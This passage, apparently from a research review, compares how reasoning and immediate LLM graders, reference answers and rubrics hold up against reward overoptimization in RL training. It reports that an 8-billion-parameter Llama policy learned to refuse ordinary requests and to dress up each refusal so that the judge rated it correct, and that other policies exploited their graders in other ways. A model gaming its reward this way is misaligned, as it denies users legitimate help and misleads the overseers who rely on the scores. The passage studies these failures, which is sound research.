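| 4 billion, reasoning copied from gold judge, then RL | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from gold judge, then RL | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by RL alone | 85.1 | Fell |
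| 8 billion, reasoning learned by RL alone | 86.0 | Fell |

Rubrics written by the gold judge gave the immediate scorer the highest agreement with that judge in the table, but policies trained against the scorer still learned to exploit it. The 4-billion-parameter grader that had copied the gold judge's reasoning agreed with the judge less, but its policies kept gaining gold reward. Longer reasoning also helped. A grader that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse exploitation than one that averaged 200, and both did worse than one that averaged 982.

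The researchers then read about 100 answers from a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to surround each refusal with text that led the judge to rate the refusal as right, and it did this consistently. The same policy did well on a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 rated its creative writing above that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

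The gold score had stopped measuring quality. The successful graders had learned to reason like the gold judge and had probably learned its errors too, so a policy that got undeserved high scores from one also got them from the other. With the other graders, the gap between the training score and the gold score was at least a warning.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found the opposite ranking in creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that was trained on votes on Reddit stories and answered without reasoning. They trained smaller Qwen graders to predict its choices. The policies repeatedly generated new pairs of stories and were trained with direct preference optimization on the graders' choices between them.

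Graders that reasoned were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the policy trained with a grader that answered immediately. The average gap between the policies' peak ratings was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of about two in three. The gap was larger than the measured statistical uncertainty in five of the eight comparisons.

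The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev's reasoning graders were trained by reinforcement learning alone, as were the reasoning graders that failed in the other study. In both studies, the best graders reasoned if the gold judge reasoned and answered immediately if it did not. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences may explain part of their result. When a different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by immediate graders won 42, which is too close to half to favor either kind of grader.

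Neither study trained a policy with a scalar reward model, so both give only indirect evidence of how today's graders compare with those of 2022. They give little reason to expect that reasoning alone removes overoptimization.

### Information that the policy lacks

A grader with the right information has an easier task than the policy, as with the dose in Gunjal's bicarbonate rubric.

When Liu, Wang and colleagues showed their grader the correct answers, its accuracy on checkable tasks rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. Having the grader make 32 judgments without the answers had raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

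| Task | Without the correct answer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 55.6% | 99.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 68.8% | 97.5% |
| Programming | 50.1% | 86.6% |
| Precise instructions | 59.8% | 75.9% |

The reference helped most where there was a single answer to match. Two correct programs can look quite different, and there are many ways to follow an instruction, so comparing a response with one good example is less informative. Most soft tasks allow even more variety among good answers. Even so, in Gunjal's medical training, a reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric did.

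Good criteria also give a grader information. In a small test, Liu, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles and kept those that led it to correct judgments. These principles raised an untrained Gemma grader's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 59.1% to 68.0%, while principles that Gemma wrote itself raised it to 64.0%. GPT-4o gained less than two points from the selected principles and nothing from its own unselected ones. The gains from selected principles probably overstate what a developer would get on new questions, because the selection used the correct judgments, which the developer would not have.

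People also had extra information in the earlier period. Uesato's raters had a reference solution beside them when they marked solutions. But the reward model trained on their marks scored new solutions without one, and Wen's reward models were never given the passage that the arguments were about. Unlike these reward models, a grader can have the extra information when it scores.

Giving the grader a reference answer may also make exploitation harder, because the policy cannot rewrite it. Only the policy's own text misled the gold judge into approving refusals. A reference answer might not have helped, though, since the judge could already see the user's request and still accepted the refusal. Yu's program-checked criteria leave less room for persuasion, but few soft tasks have many criteria that a program can check.

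Sources and tools could extend this to questions without a reference answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics for checking an answer's claims against an external knowledge base. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest giving graders search engines and code interpreters, but they did not test this.

### Skills learned on checkable tasks

A policy today may start from a much stronger model than InstructGPT's did, one that training on verifiable rewards has already taught to reason. This could matter a great deal, because the ideal result of RLHF is a reweighted version of the starting model.

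Suppose a reward multiplies the odds of an excellent answer by 1,000. If the starting model writes such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, the trained policy writes one about 9% of the time. If the starting model writes one once in 100 attempts, the trained policy does so about 91% of the time. The same imperfect reward can therefore look weak on one model and powerful on another. This arithmetic also applies to persuasive wrong answers, which a stronger model may also be more likely to write.

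The best measurement of transfer from checkable to soft tasks comes from a test of graders. Liu, Wang and colleagues retrained two graders without the MATH comparisons, which a program had labelled by checking final answers. On difficult chat comparisons, the larger grader's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 70.4% and the smaller one's from 74.3% to 63.4%. On easy chat comparisons, both did slightly better without the mathematics. The researchers did not replace the missing examples, so part of the loss may come from having less data.

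Skill at checkable tasks did not carry over to every kind of judgment. On a sample of 300 RewardBench comparisons, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.6% on reasoning but 73.3% on safety. The specially trained 27-billion-parameter grader scored 83.8% on reasoning and 88.0% on safety on the full test. DeepSeek-R1 was not trained as a grader, which may partly explain its lower safety score.

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* found that rubric training on scientific documents improved results in mathematics. RLHF, by contrast, had left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged. One difference is that the rubrics rewarded scientific content, while general preferences often reward tone and format.

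It is less clear that a policy needs to reason explicitly to benefit from a soft reward. *RRC* (2026), which trains policies with generative reward models, reports that removing explicit reasoning caused no noticeable loss on some benchmarks, including MATH. Its authors suspect this is because much of the reasoning in their fine-tuning data was in an ordinary chat format. On balance, the stronger starting models are a reason to expect more from soft rewards than InstructGPT achieved, but they don't make the rewards more reliable.

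### Replacing the grader

In 2022, developers usually kept the reward model fixed during a training run and needed fresh human comparisons to improve it. Developers can now improve a grader in an afternoon by switching to a better general-purpose model or rewriting the grader's instructions.

Larger graders do help. In Raychev's experiments, replacing a 4-billion-parameter immediate grader with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy by 231 Elo points, enough to win almost four comparisons in five. Mahmoud's stronger grader also reduced exploitation.

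But developers need a way to tell which grader is better, and accuracy on fixed comparisons can mislead them. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning grader at several points in its training, and the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Rewriting a grader's instructions isn't always enough. Liu, Yu and colleagues changed the gold judge's instructions several times to target the refusals, but it still approved the refusals.

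*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* goes further and argues that rubrics and models develop together, with some systems revising their own criteria as they train. The paper is more a history of the field than a test of whether these revisions keep up with the policy being trained. Because policies improve too, a grader that is better than last year's may judge the current policy no better than the old grader judged the old one.

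### Stronger policies, longer runs and fewer readers

Other changes since 2022 make the earlier warnings more relevant. A stronger policy may find a grader's mistakes sooner. With Raychev's 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step run, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With an immediate grader of the same size, larger policies reached higher ratings without this early decline. Gao also found no difference in where policies of two sizes peaked, so the pattern may depend on the grader.

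A policy doesn't have to be stronger than its grader to exploit it. The Llama policy that learned to refuse had 8 billion parameters, and the judge it exploited had about 120 billion. Two Qwen policies trained the same way scored much lower on the public benchmark, so something about the starting model besides its size seems to matter.

A short run can also end before a policy finds the most rewarding exploit. In Liu and Yu's experiment, gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. The researchers took this as a sign that the policies had explored enough to discover an effective strategy. Many of the rubric experiments lasted 600 steps or fewer, though a step is not the same amount of training in every study.

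Raters compared the policies' summaries throughout the 2020 summarization study. Two large language models missed a problem that anyone comparing the refusals with real essays would have noticed immediately. For one of Raychev's policies, 94% of the best-rated outputs opened with the same line, which a reader would also notice within minutes.

Finding a common exploit does not require reading many answers. If 1% of answers contain an exploit, someone who reads 100 random answers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and someone who reads 300 has a 95% chance. These figures assume that the reader recognizes the exploit, which is likely for a pointless refusal and much less likely for a subtle medical error or for programs like those that fooled Wen's raters.

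### How close is the precedent?

One argument for treating RLHF as a close precedent is that the basic arrangement has not changed. A policy is still trained to raise a model's score on tasks that no program can check, and training still favours whatever that model scores too highly. Quality eventually fell with Gao's reward models, with direct preference optimization and with rubric graders. A grader that wrote nearly a thousand tokens of reasoning for each answer did no better in the end, because it rewarded refusals. Better graders have mostly delayed the decline, as larger reward models did in 2022.

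The earlier record is arguably a weak precedent, because much of the apparent limit of learned rewards was a lack of information. Most of the older reward models could not check anything, since Anthropic's could not open a link and Wen's could not read the passage. A grader with the right source can catch errors that these models could not. The rise from 59.8% to 91.6% is far larger than any gain reward models got from a doubling of data or size. Developers can run verifiable rewards for a long time because the check doesn't depend on how convincing an answer sounds, and a well-informed grader comes closer to such a check than any earlier reward model did.

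Both sides can accept all of these experiments. They disagree about whether a grader can check most of what makes a soft answer good against something the policy did not write. A grader can check a dose of bicarbonate this way, but for the plot of a story it has very little to consult outside the story itself. Medical advice is somewhere in between, since a source can confirm the facts but not whether a worried parent will find the important one. Motwani's stories improved without any such source, so a grader can be useful even when it can't check most of an answer's quality this way. Being able to do so matters more for how long a policy can train against the grader before its answers get worse.
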